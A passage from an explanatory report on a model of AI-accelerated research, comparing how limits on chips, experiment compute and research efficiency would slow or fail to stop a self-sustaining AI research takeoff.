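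Adding and removing an input have the most unequal effects under simultaneous co-limitation. Adding only compute or only researcher labor does not speed up research, but reducing either slows it immediately. With λ at 0.6, halving either input would slow progress by 34%, compared with 19% in the Cobb-Douglas laboratory with s = 1/2.

A limit on all of a laboratory's chips would slow progress more reliably than a limit on one use of them, because AI workers and experiments both need chips. If the laboratory had to halve the compute for both, progress would be 34% slower in every row of the table. A limit on experiment compute alone, which Tadepalli favored in earlier work, would have no effect at first on a laboratory with spare compute.

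If the loop can sustain itself, a one-time cut in experiment compute delays a takeoff but doesn't prevent it. In the Cobb-Douglas laboratory with s = 1/2, halving experiment compute makes every doubling take about 23% longer, but each doubling is still shorter than the last. Compute doesn't appear in the condition s × λ/β > 1, so cutting it can't change whether progress accelerates. But in a laboratory with serial limitation, the cut permanently lowers the research input that the burst can reach.

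Preventing a self-sustaining takeoff would require weakening the feedback loop. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is the best target, because lowering its return by about 6% from the central estimate would stop the acceleration, no matter how fast capability improved. But a regulator can count chips much more easily than it can limit how efficiently a laboratory uses them.
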